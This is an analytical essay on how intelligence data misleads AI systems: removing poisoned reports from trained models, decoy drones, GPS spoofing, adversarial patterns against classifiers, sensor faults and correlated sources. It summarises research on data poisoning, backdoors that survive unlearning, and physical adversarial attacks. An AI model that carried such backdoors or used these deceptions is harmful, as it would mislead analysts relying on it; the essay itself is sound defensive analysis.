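Recipients can comply with a burn notice for reports on paper or in a document store if someone attaches the notice to the right files. But the CIA's recall of Curveball's reports in 2004 would not have removed their influence from a model that had already trained on them. This may soon be a practical problem. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon announced in March 2026 that it was exploring training models on classified data.

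| Method | What the service does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Full retraining** | Removes the reports and trains again from the start | Very expensive for a large model |
| **Repeated fine-tuning** | Goes back to the general model it started from and repeats only its own additional training | Does not help if the general model is itself corrupt |
| **Machine unlearning** | Tries to remove the reports' influence from the finished model | Often leaves much of the influence in place |
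| **Removable store** | Never trains on the reports, and deletes them from the document store | Copies and summaries may remain |

DFRLab calls a full retrain the only remedy for poisoned training data. That seems slightly too strong, because Souly and colleagues saw backdoors weaken under training on clean data. But an intelligence service cannot certify that a slowly fading backdoor is gone.

Unlearning has an exact form and several approximate ones. In the exact form, developers divide the training data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate small model on each, and combine the models' answers. To remove a report, they retrain only the model that used it. This saves little work if a source filed many reports and the developers distributed them at random. The chance that a given part contains none of Curveball's 100 reports is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent, so the developers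 would almost certainly have to retrain all or nearly all of the 20 models. If they had kept each source's reports together, they would need to retrain only one.

Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead, and the evidence for them is discouraging. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several on image classifiers and language models. None reliably removed the effects of the poison, even with a fairly generous computing budget. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning had supposedly deleted, and the models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on other deleted facts. The methods had mostly made the information harder to reach rather than removing it. Newer techniques may do better, but an intelligence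 service would need proof before it trusted one to remove the effects of a known fabricator's reports.

For most purposes, the safest choice is therefore to keep human reports out of training and in a store from which they can be deleted. The model would still weigh sources poorly, but an officer could delete a report in an afternoon. Deletion may not change the answers, however. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claims was similar, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and GDI did not establish why the numbers were so close. The claims may have remained available on sites outside the list.

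A service that deleted Curveball's reports in 2004 but left the October 2002 estimate in the data store would have had the same problem. To withdraw a source completely, a service also needs provenance records for every assessment, label and saved summary that drew on the source's reports.

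## How do adversaries deceive sensors?

Corrupting a model's training data takes access, time or luck. An enemy who wants to mislead the system right away can instead change what its sensors pick up. The sensor usually still works, and the mistake comes when a person or program infers what is out there from an accurate measurement.

At the depot with the three reported launchers, an enemy could bring about that mistake in four ways:

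| Route | What the sensor records correctly | The false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Decoy** | The outline or radar echo of a dummy | A working launcher stands in the depot |
| **False signal** | A radio transmission with a certain content and timing | The sender is who, or where, the signal implies |
| **Misleading pattern** | A real launcher with a printed pattern on its roof | The classifier's answer, "no launcher" |
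| **Fabricated file** | Nothing, or a different scene | The picture shows the depot on the stated day |

### Decoy drones over Ukraine

A decoy has to match only what the sensor measures. An essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, applies this to radios, arguing that a decoy should imitate the signature the adversary is searching for. *Ukraine Decoy UAV*, by the naval analyst H. I. Sutton, describes a Ukrainian decoy drone whose body is a plastic pipe with a radar reflector inside. Radar waves pass through the plastic, so the reflector produces most of the echo. Russia had tried hanging reflectors from balloons in early 2023, apparently with little success, perhaps because balloons move at the wrong speed even when their echo is right.

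Russia's main long-range attack drone is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which usually carries 50 kilograms of explosive. Russia builds its own version, the Geran-2. Since 2024 it has launched these drones with two cheap imitations, the Gerbera and the Parodiya. The Gerbera is made of materials such as plywood and foam, weighs at most 18 kilograms and has a wingspan of 2.5 metres, according to the Jerusalem Post (2025).

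Maurin (2026) writes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that both imitations carry a Luneburg lens. A small foam aircraft reflects little radar energy on its own. The lens is a sphere that focuses the incoming wave onto a reflective coating on its far side, which sends the wave back towards the radar. As a result, the Parodiya looks like the much larger Shahed on a radar screen, Ukrainian News reports. The radar measures the echo correctly, but a strong echo is poor evidence of a large, armed drone.

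Associated Press' *Operation False Target* traces the plan to late 2022, relying on an anonymous person familiar with Russian drone production who said the aim was to leave the enemy in "complete uncertainty" about which drones were deadly. Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, told the agency in November 2024 that each drone was "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude. A Ukrainian soldier who shoots down drones said his unit could tell which kind it had hit only from the wreckage.

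Russia's decoy drones work even though the Ukrainians know that every large raid contains them. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) distinguishes deception that increases ambiguity from deception that makes the wrong answer look attractive. The double agents who led Germany to expect the Allied landing at Calais used the second kind. Russia's decoys increase ambiguity, and exposing the scheme does not defeat it, because a crew that knows four drones in ten are foam still has to decide whether the one in front of it is real.

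The decoys' share of attacks has fallen somewhat:

- In November 2024, the Associated Press's two informants put it at more than half.
- Ihnat gave a figure of 50 per cent in February 2025, according to Romanenko (2025), in *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*, and 40 per cent that October, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*.
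- In December 2025, Russia launched 5,131 drones, of which 3,065 were strike drones. These official figures, which Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, compiled, leave about 40 per cent as decoys.
- In February 2026, about 37 per cent of 5,059 drones were of other types than the Shahed, mostly Gerberas, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation.
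- In April 2026, the figures in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* imply about 34 per cent, since 4,335 of 6,583 drones were strike drones.

Maurin's figure of 50 per cent is therefore too high as a recent average, though it can be right for a single night. On the night of 5–6 December 2025, Russia launched 653 drones, of which about 300 were strike drones, so some 54 per cent were decoys. Anokhin finds that decoys usually make up a larger share of mass raids than of small ones. Nearly all these figures come from the Ukrainian military, which can examine the wreckage it recovers but must estimate the rest.

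Decoys also distort the record that analysts use later. The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) reports that decoys make it hard to establish how many real Shaheds Russia has used. A forecasting model trained on raw launch counts would overestimate Russia's stock of armed drones.

### What a decoy costs each side

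Maurin puts the price of these decoys below $10,000. That is plausible for the Gerbera, whose electronics cost no more than $200 and whose most expensive part is the engine, according to Ukrainian News. Estimates for an armed Shahed range from about $35,000 to the $50,000 reported by the Associated Press. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* puts a Patriot interceptor missile at over $3 million, at least 300 times the price of a $10,000 decoy, and one type of missile fired by the NASAMS air defence system at slightly over $1 million.

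Ukraine responded with small drones that hunt other drones. According to Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026), they cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, succeed more than 60 per cent of the time, and accounted for more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds that Ukraine brought down in February 2026.

The next table gives the cost of destroying one armed drone when 40 per cent of the targets are decoys and the defender fires at every target until it falls. The figures are based on the generous assumption that missiles never miss, and on interceptor drones succeeding 60 per cent of the time.

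| Weapon | Without decoys | With 40% decoys |
|---|---|---|
| **Patriot missile** | $3 million | $5 million |
| **NASAMS missile** | $1 million | $1.7 million |
| **Interceptor drone** | $5,000–8,300 | $8,300–13,900 |

Decoys raise the defender's costs by two-thirds in every row, because 1/0.6 is about 1.67. The extra cost is ruinous if the defender uses missiles. With interceptor drones, bringing down each decoy costs $5,000 to $8,300, so Russia spends more than the defender on a decoy that costs nearly $10,000, but less on a much cheaper one.

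Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* objects that such cost comparisons omit a benefit of the best missiles, which also keep enemy aircraft away. That is true, but it also means that a Patriot wasted on a foam decoy is a greater loss than its price suggests, since the missile is then unavailable for a better target. Anokhin notes that large drone raids usually accompany missile attacks and serve mainly to exhaust the defences. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* judges that Ukraine has kept a favourable exchange of costs over the whole campaign, but has run down its Western interceptors in doing so.

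The balance also changes quickly. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that the number of jet-powered drones Russia launched rose from about 350 in June 2026 to 1,500 in July, and that Ukraine's interception rate fell. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) cites Ihnat's October figures of more than 4,000 jet-powered drones and 4,740 propeller-driven ones.

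### A false call for help

A decoy can also gather information. The Associated Press described one that used a live camera to locate Ukrainian air defences and sent their positions to Russia before crashing. Defenders who reacted to it revealed where they were.

Maurin did something similar by radio. On the night of 5 January 2025 he was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, and his unit was due to occupy a trench at Kotlyne the next day. Nobody at the post knew whether Ukrainian or Russian soldiers held the trench. The Ukrainians knew that the Russians were listening to their radio traffic, so Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called the command post for help.

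Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leave a bunker with a third, who was unarmed. They began to search the trench. Maurin concluded that Russian soldiers held the position, apparently with a prisoner, and had come out to check on the call. The unit had learned who was in the trench without sending anyone there and confirmed that the Russians were acting on what they overheard. Maurin says the unit later used the same trick to pretend it still held ground while it evacuated survivors elsewhere.

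The Russian receiver worked properly. It picked up a real transmission of a Ukrainian soldier's voice, and only the soldier's apparent location was false. Recordings can also mislead an enemy about where soldiers are. Ryan and Singer report that before an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play soldiers' voices and suggest troops where there were none.

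Maurin's account is from a single participant and concerns people who heard a call and went to look. He proposes that armies use the same methods against software that detects and classifies targets, but he says he has not observed an effect on automated classifiers. He also has a commercial interest in the idea because he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys imitating military signatures.

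Maurin's proposal to target the whole automated chain departs from American doctrine. As Ryan and Singer summarise it, that doctrine treats the enemy's sensors as a channel for reaching the real target, the person who decides. The difference matters most where software acts on information, or discards it, before anyone has looked at it.

### False positions at sea

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so very small timing errors shift the calculated position a long way. Spoofing supplies imitation signals with the wrong timing, which the receiver measures and processes correctly but which give it the wrong position. Jamming instead drowns out the real signals with noise.

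At sea, a false position in a ship's navigation receiver also reaches anyone tracking the ship, because large ships broadcast their identity, position and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Tracking companies collect these messages and use software to turn them into routes. A message can be received correctly and still contain a false position. A crew that wants to hide a port visit can get the same result by transmitting invented coordinates.

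In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, the maritime analytics company Windward counted about 970 ships a day with disrupted positions in the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. One was the tanker Front Eagle, which appeared in tracking data to be on land in Iran on 15 June. Two days later it collided with another tanker, the Adalynn, in the Gulf of Oman. The energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement, so the interference may not have contributed.

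Tracking software can easily reject a position that puts a tanker on dry land by checking it against a map. But this leaves a gap in the ship's track, which helps a ship that wants to load cargo unobserved. When nearly a thousand ships have wrong positions at once, one that has falsified its own no longer stands out. A shift of two kilometres in open water would look ordinary, but it could make a ship appear to be on the wrong side of a maritime border, or close enough to another ship for software to record a meeting that never took place.

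### Patterns that mislead a classifier

An adversarial pattern is designed to deceive only a program, whereas a decoy would often deceive a person as well. The pattern exploits the way a classifier adds up evidence from many points in an image.

The simplest classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel, x, by a learned weight, w, and adds the results:

score = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>

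If someone changes every pixel by a small amount ε, each in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 10,000 pixels and an average absolute weight of 0.01, that sum is 100. Changing each pixel by 2 per cent of the brightness range then lowers the score by 2, which may be enough to change the label from "launcher" to "lorry", though a person would hardly notice the difference. Modern classifiers are more complicated, but small changes can accumulate in them in much the same way.

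An enemy usually cannot edit a satellite's images, so he has to put a pattern on the object itself that still works when the angle, light and distance change. In the best-known physical test, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car, the classifier misread it as the different sign they had chosen. The researchers had full access to the classifier, which an enemy seldom has.

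In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du and colleagues placed printed patterns on or beside cars, which substantially reduced a detector's ability to find the cars in overhead images. They identified weather, light, season and distance as obstacles to using such patterns against satellites. Distance matters because it limits resolution. At 30 centimetres per pixel, roughly the best that commercial satellites offer, a lorry roof of three metres by six fills only 200 pixels, and any detail smaller than a pixel blurs away. From a low drone at one centimetre per pixel, the same roof fills 180,000 pixels.

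Cruder measures may be enough in practice. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres laid on the wings of Russian aircraft made it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise them as aircraft. A human analyst would still recognise them. Moore's remark concerns real military imagery, but it is an official's comment rather than a measured success rate, and the 84.8 per cent for the stop sign cannot be used to estimate how often tyres work.

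### Files that no sensor produced

An adversary with access to the data passing between a sensor and an analyst can deceive the analyst without deceiving the sensor. They can insert images, radio messages or coordinates that no sensor recorded, or change the date or location attached to a genuine image.

After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures that it said showed Ukrainian missile launchers away from their base that day. The investigative group Bellingcat compared the vegetation and ground in the pictures with commercial satellite images and concluded in 2015 that the Russian pictures were weeks older than their stated dates. A false date can make even an unedited picture misleading. Bellingcat also claimed that someone had edited the pictures, but image specialists doubted one of the methods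 it used to support that claim. The dating argument did not depend on that method.

Image generators have also made it easier to fabricate images. The danger to an intelligence service depends on where the file comes from. An image from social media or a commercial broker may have been handled by many more people than one from the service's own satellite, and decision support systems such as Maven draw on both kinds of source. A digital signature that the camera adds when it takes a photograph can reveal later changes to the file, but it can't show whether a launcher in the photograph is real or a dummy.

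### Are machines easier to fool than people?

Some tests suggest that simple tricks can deceive AI systems that detect people. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a trial in which engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training such a system by having US Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. A sentry would have noticed the box, because the Marines under it were giggling. The system had learned what walking Marines looked like, but had no wider understanding that would make a moving box suspicious.

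In a 2020 essay for The Forge, an Australian defence website, Jacob Simpson argues that a system can be easier to exploit than a human once an enemy learns what triggers its alarms. If a sudden rise in transport flights counts as a sign of attack, the enemy can keep each day's flights just below the threshold. The software then raises no alert, so the preparations stay hidden even though every flight is visible. An error at this stage affects every later one, including the recommendation that reaches the commander.

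But people are not hard to fool either. The soldiers at Kotlyne left their bunker in response to a radio call. Early in the war, Russian forces south of Kharkiv fired on mannequins in a trench, according to War on the Rocks. Ihnat's crews could not pick out the foam drones because nothing on their screens distinguished them. If a sensor does not capture the difference between a real object and an imitation, neither a person nor a program can find it in the data. Software is at a disadvantage to people when the image shows the difference but recognising it takes general knowledge, as with the box and the tyres.

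The main argument in favour of machines is that they can learn. Maurin accepts that a decoy may work only while it is new, because a system trained on confirmed examples will label a known fake. He treats this as a hypothesis, and suggests that even a rejected decoy uses up an analyst's attention or a classifier's capacity. Simpson also expects a system to adjust after its first mistakes, but adds that an enemy can exploit this. If software keeps learning from live data, a slow build-up of false activity can teach it to treat preparations for an attack as normal.

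Retraining needs confirmed examples, and Ukraine has them because decoys fall on its territory. A service watching a depot inside a hostile state may never learn which launchers were dummies. Even a well-trained filter can be a poor bargain. Suppose that software had recognised 90 per cent of the decoys in December 2025 and mistaken 5 per cent of the armed drones for decoys, and that crews had ignored everything it called a decoy:

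| | Drones launched | Drones ignored |
|---|---|---|
| **Decoys** | 2,066 | 1,859 |
| **Armed drones** | 3,065 | 153 |

Anokhin counts 886 hits that month, or 29 per cent of the armed drones. At that rate, about 44 of the 153 would have got through anyway. If all 153 reached their targets, there would be 109 more hits, a rise of 12 per cent. Not shooting at 1,859 decoys would save between $9 million and $15 million in interceptor drones, or roughly $85,000 to $142,000 for each extra hit. CSIS estimates that Russia pays about $350,000 for every target it strikes with Shahed-type drones, so Ukraine would save less than half as much per extra hit as Russia spends on each strike. The filter would make more sense for deciding which drones to shoot at with scarce missiles, with cheap interceptors sent after the rest.

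Russia can also arm a drone that defenders recognise as a decoy. Ukrinform reported in October 2025 that Gerberas could carry explosives. Rushton reports that Ukrainian military intelligence has since examined a larger version, the Gerbera-2, with a range of 1,200 kilometres and a 25-kilogram warhead, half the Shahed's usual load. Software that had learned from a year of wreckage to dismiss anything resembling a Gerbera might also dismiss the armed ones.

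## How do sensors mislead when nobody is deceiving them?

Sensors also produce false data when no enemy is involved. Parts wear out, clocks slip, technicians make mistakes and the weather changes. A simple equation describes the result:

reading = true value + error

Sensor faults are unintended errors in the readings, and each common type follows a different pattern. In the invented examples below, a receiver across the border measures the direction of radio transmissions from the depot where the clerk reported three launchers. The true direction is 40 degrees clockwise from north.

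| Fault | What happens to the error | What the receiver records |
|---|---|---|
| **Constant offset** | It stays the same | 43 degrees every day |
| **Drift** | It grows slowly | 40.1 degrees, then 40.2 the next day |
| **Stuck value** | It changes whenever the true value does | 40 degrees, even after the transmitter has moved |
| **Dropout** | There is no reading | Nothing, or a zero that software puts in the gap |
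| **Excess noise** | It jumps about at random | 31 degrees, then 47, then 42 |
| **Wrong time or place stamp** | The value is right for another moment or place | 40 degrees, stored under the wrong date |

Noise is the easiest of these faults to reduce, even though it looks the worst. If the random error is typically 5 degrees, averaging 100 independent readings cuts it to 5 / √100, or half a degree, but averaging does not reduce an offset of 3 degrees. Recording a missing reading as zero is also misleading here, because zero degrees is a valid direction, due north. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, point out that a biased, stuck or badly timed sensor can keep producing plausible data.

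### Learning from a drifting sensor

Suppose the bearings recorded by a direction-finding receiver drift upward by 0.1 degrees a day. After 60 days, it records 46 degrees for a depot transmitter whose true bearing is 40. If the depot is 50 kilometres away, the error moves the transmitter about 5 kilometres sideways on the map. Another unit's radio, 5 kilometres to the other side, would appear to be at the depot.

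A model could learn the normal direction of the depot's traffic and flag any reading more than 2 degrees away from it. If its developers train it once, before the drift begins, it flags the receiver on day 21. If they retrain it every week on the previous seven days of readings, it never does, because each retraining includes the error in what the model treats as normal. After the retraining on day 56, the model's normal value is the average for days 50 to 56, which is 45.3 degrees. By day 63, just before the next retraining, the receiver records 46.3 degrees, only 1 degree higher. If engineers then repair the receiver, its readings fall back to 40 degrees and the model flags them even though they are correct.

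Developers have good reason to retrain a model often, to keep up with real changes. But an engineer can't tell from the readings alone whether the receiver or the transmitter is moving. He could find out by pointing the receiver at something in a known position, such as a civilian broadcasting mast. If the mast seems to have moved 6 degrees, the error is in the receiver.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers may have weeks to notice drift, but a constant offset can cause damage within minutes if software acts on the reading directly. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had MCAS, a flight-control program that pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. A vane on each side of the nose measured this angle, known as the angle of attack, but MCAS used only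 one of the two vanes on any flight.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that the plane's left angle-of-attack vane read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. Mechanics had installed the vane the day before the crash. MCAS, a program meant to prevent stalls, responded to a danger that did not exist. Each time the captain brought the nose up, the program pushed it down again, more than 20 times. The crew of the previous flight had the same fault, but they switched off the motor that MCAS controlled and landed safely.

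On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the left vane's reading jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off, while the right vane's stayed near 15. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, but their American counterparts thought a bird had probably hit the vane. In both accidents the other vane was working, so comparing the two readings could have revealed the error. Boeing's revised software makes that comparison and keeps MCAS off if the readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

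Engineers wrote the rules for MCAS, which did not use machine learning, and anyone who read those rules could see that the system depended on one vane. The danger of letting software treat a single reading as the truth also applies to analytic AI. Dependence on one sensor is harder to find in a learned model because it lies in thousands or millions of numbers that nobody can read like a rule. Developers have to test for it by removing or corrupting each sensor's data and watching what the model does.

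### A working sensor in unfamiliar conditions

A sensor can work properly and still lead to a wrong conclusion. On 26 September 1983 Oko, a Soviet satellite system that watched for the glow of rocket engines, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radars had found nothing. He also said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. Most of what the public knows about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years afterwards.

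The usual explanation of the alarm is that sunlight reflected off high clouds while the Sun, a satellite and the American missile fields were in an unusual alignment. The satellite's detectors picked up real light, but the system's software misclassified it as a missile launch.

Oko used rules written by its designers rather than machine learning, but a learned classifier can fail in much the same way when conditions differ from those in its training data. A classifier trained on summer photographs might label a snow-covered launcher as a lorry, and even give that label a high score, although the camera recorded the scene accurately.

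Weather and visibility affect how well military software identifies objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures are old, and they do not distinguish between two possible causes. Fog may hide a launcher, in which case more training would help very little. Or fog may only make the image look unlike the training images, in which case training on photographs of launchers in fog could solve the problem.

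### How much faults damage learned models

Windmann and colleagues tested forecasting models on real records from four places: an air-quality station in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and 862 traffic sensors on freeways around San Francisco. Each model received 96 hours of data and had to predict the next six or 96. The researchers corrupted the 96 hours with one simulated fault at a time, compared the forecast with what actually happened, and calculated:

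degradation = forecast error with the fault / forecast error without it

A score of 2 means that the fault doubled the error, measured as the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The eight faults included drift, noise, stuck values and missing data, and each varied in severity. At its most severe, the missing-data fault removed half of the 96 hours of data.

Models that did best on clean data often did worse than others on faulty data. On the traffic records without faults, the model PatchTST had an error of 0.453, 21 per cent lower than ModernTCN's 0.575. Under the fault that affected each model most, PatchTST had the larger error. On the wind turbine records, two models did slightly better than a third on clean data but worse on faulty data. Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model not trained on these records, degraded more than any other model on the transformer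 and traffic data. A service that chose its software by ordinary test scores could therefore unknowingly choose a fragile model.

No remedy worked on every dataset. Adversarial training, which trains a model on small changes chosen to do it the most harm, reduced degradation on the air-quality and wind turbine records, where noise was usually the most damaging fault. It increased degradation on the traffic records, where missing and stuck data did more harm. Training on simulated faults related but not identical to the test faults helped with traffic but gave inconsistent results on the air-quality and turbine records. Another technique, which rescales each stretch of data by its own average and spread, lowered the average error on clean traffic data by 0.063 but raised the average error under the worst fault by 0.071.

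Developers have a more dependable remedy for sensors that stop working completely. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) tested a model that used eight sensors to detect events. The researchers trained one version normally and another with sensor dropout, which hides some sensors during training so that the model cannot rely too heavily on any of them. The scores below give the chance that the model ranks a real event above a non-event, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

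| Sensors lost | Normal training | Training with sensor dropout |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| **Four of eight** | 0.741 | 0.982 |
| **Seven of eight** | 0.543 | 0.586 |

With half its sensors gone, the normally trained model lost about half of its advantage over guessing, while the version with extra training lost hardly any. The extra training did not make the model measurably worse when all the sensors worked. A missing sensor is easier to handle than one that gives false readings, because software can detect that the data have stopped, whereas the Lion Air vane kept supplying false readings until the crash.

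Neither experiment used military sensors. Windmann and colleagues also warn that their test does not measure how often faults occur in service, and that a good score does not prove that a system is safe. Real faults can also occur together, which their test did not cover.

### Records that were once correct

An outdated record was right when the sensor made it and became wrong because the world changed, whereas a faulty reading is wrong from the start. An outdated record resembles a stuck value, but the sensor has no broken part for an engineer to find, so only a newer observation can show the problem.

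On 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children, according to a letter to the defence secretary from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026). The building had once been part of the military base next door. People briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

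The Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026), relaying American press reports, said that newer satellite images, from 2018, showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and that an American analyst noted the changes in 2019. The analyst entered the note in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures. Better software for searching the main database would not have helped, because the note was not there.

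People who know about the strike disagree about how far AI was to blame. Semafor's sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The article observes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. By September, officials were telling American reporters that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent data. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN sources who gave a different account. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency".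 Both accounts may be true, since some staff could have overridden warnings while others waited for warnings that Maven did not provide.

The Pentagon had not published its investigation of the Minab strike by mid-October, so the American account of the causes still depends on unnamed officials. Bloomberg reported that the document blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and too much reliance on AI, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes in the Minab strike and another, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Crust News adds that the mission judged the military's failure to keep its target records current to be worse than negligence.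 The State Department rejected the mission's findings as not credible.

Even a slow rate of change can make an old list dangerous. Suppose, to take an invented rate, that one military site in 1,000 passes into civilian use each year. After ten years without a review, the share of wrong entries is 1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 per cent. The Decoder reports that Maven, which had Anthropic's Claude model built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. At that error rate, about ten of them would no longer be military sites. A service could tolerate so small an error in an archive, but it becomes serious when software turns the archive into a list of targets.

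A service can reduce the risk by recording in each entry when someone last observed the site, and by requiring a new observation before anyone acts on an old entry. The date of the last edit is not enough, because correcting the spelling of a place name would make a ten-year-old observation look new.

### Why faults and deception need different responses

Faults depend on physics, wear and the quality of maintenance, so engineers can use past failures to estimate future ones. If three of a service's 100 receivers drifted last year, about three will probably drift next year, provided their age and upkeep stay the same. If a receiver drifts by 0.1 degrees a day, recalibrating it every 20 days keeps its error to 2 degrees or less.

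Past deceptions are a poorer guide to future ones, because opponents adapt, as Russia did when it armed the Gerbera decoy drone. The number of decoys a service finds in peacetime also doesn't predict how many it will meet on the first day of a war, since the enemy may be saving its best ones.

A fixed timetable works well for maintenance, because a receiver drifts at the same rate whether or not engineers always inspect it on the first of the month. But an enemy who learns the timetable can plan around it. An army that knows a satellite passes over the depot at ten each morning can move its launchers at eleven. To catch deception, a service has to vary the time and type of its checks and keep them secret.

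Secrecy can protect against deception, but it makes accidental faults harder to prevent. Indonesia published what went wrong with the Lion Air vane, which helped airlines and regulators everywhere without making another crash more likely. An intelligence service that published its method of recognising dummy launchers would show the enemy what to improve. It may therefore have to keep quiet about a weakness that its allies' systems share.

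Confusing faults with deception can do harm in either direction. If technicians treat spoofing as a fault, they may test the receiver, find nothing wrong and put it back into service while the false signal continues. Frequent faults make this more likely, because operators get used to dismissing strange readings. If analysts treat a fault as deception, they may read hostile intent into an accident. The analysts who studied Curveball's reports made a similar mistake about a real wall. Petrov could have made the same mistake in 1983, when a reflection off a cloud looked like the start of a nuclear war.

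## When does agreement between sources count as evidence?

An intelligence service that doubts a report usually looks for a second one. If another source also says that three launchers arrived at the depot, an analyst will have more confidence in the clerk's story, and a language model summarising both reports will probably write with more certainty. How much confidence the second report should add depends on whether the two sources could be wrong for the same reason.

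### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the amount. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a source would report launchers 80 per cent of the time when they were there and 20 per cent of the time when they were not, his ratio would be 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. A source who reported launchers every week would never miss a real one, but his ratio would be 1, so his reports would not be evidence that launchers were there.

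If an analyst initially gives the claim a 10 per cent chance, the odds are 1 to 9. One report with a ratio of 4 makes them 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. A second, independent report with the same ratio makes them 16 to 9, or 64 per cent. But if the second source merely copied the first, he would have repeated the claim whether or not the launchers had arrived, so his report has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 31 per cent. The language models that changed their answers when the same table appeared twice were counting a copy as new evidence.

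The analyst often does not know whether the second source copied the first. If there is an even chance that he did, the second source would confirm a true claim 90 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and a false one 60 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). The ratio is therefore 1.5, and the probability rises only to 40 per cent. A program that stores reports of unknown origin could discount them in this way instead of treating them as independent.

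### When one opponent controls all the sources

Sources who have never met can still be wrong together if the same opponent controls them. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the neighbouring state's security service controls every source reporting on the depot and makes them all confirm the launchers, true or not. Otherwise the sources are honest and independent, with the same 80 and 20 per cent as before. The joint likelihood ratio for *k* sources who all agree is:

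joint ratio = (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8<sup>k</sup>) / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2<sup>k</sup>)

The top line is the chance of *k* confirmations if the launchers are there, and the bottom line is the chance if they are not. In both lines, 0.25 is the probability that the opponent controls every source, which makes confirmation certain. The next table starts from the same 10 per cent.

| Agreeing sources | Joint ratio if certainly independent | Probability that the claim is true | Joint ratio with a 25% chance of control | Probability that the claim is true | Probability that the opponent controls the sources |
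|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4 | 31% | 2.13 | 19.1% | 56% |
| **2** | 16 | 64% | 2.61 | 22.5% | 77% |
| **3** | 64 | 88% | 2.48 | 21.6% | 85% |
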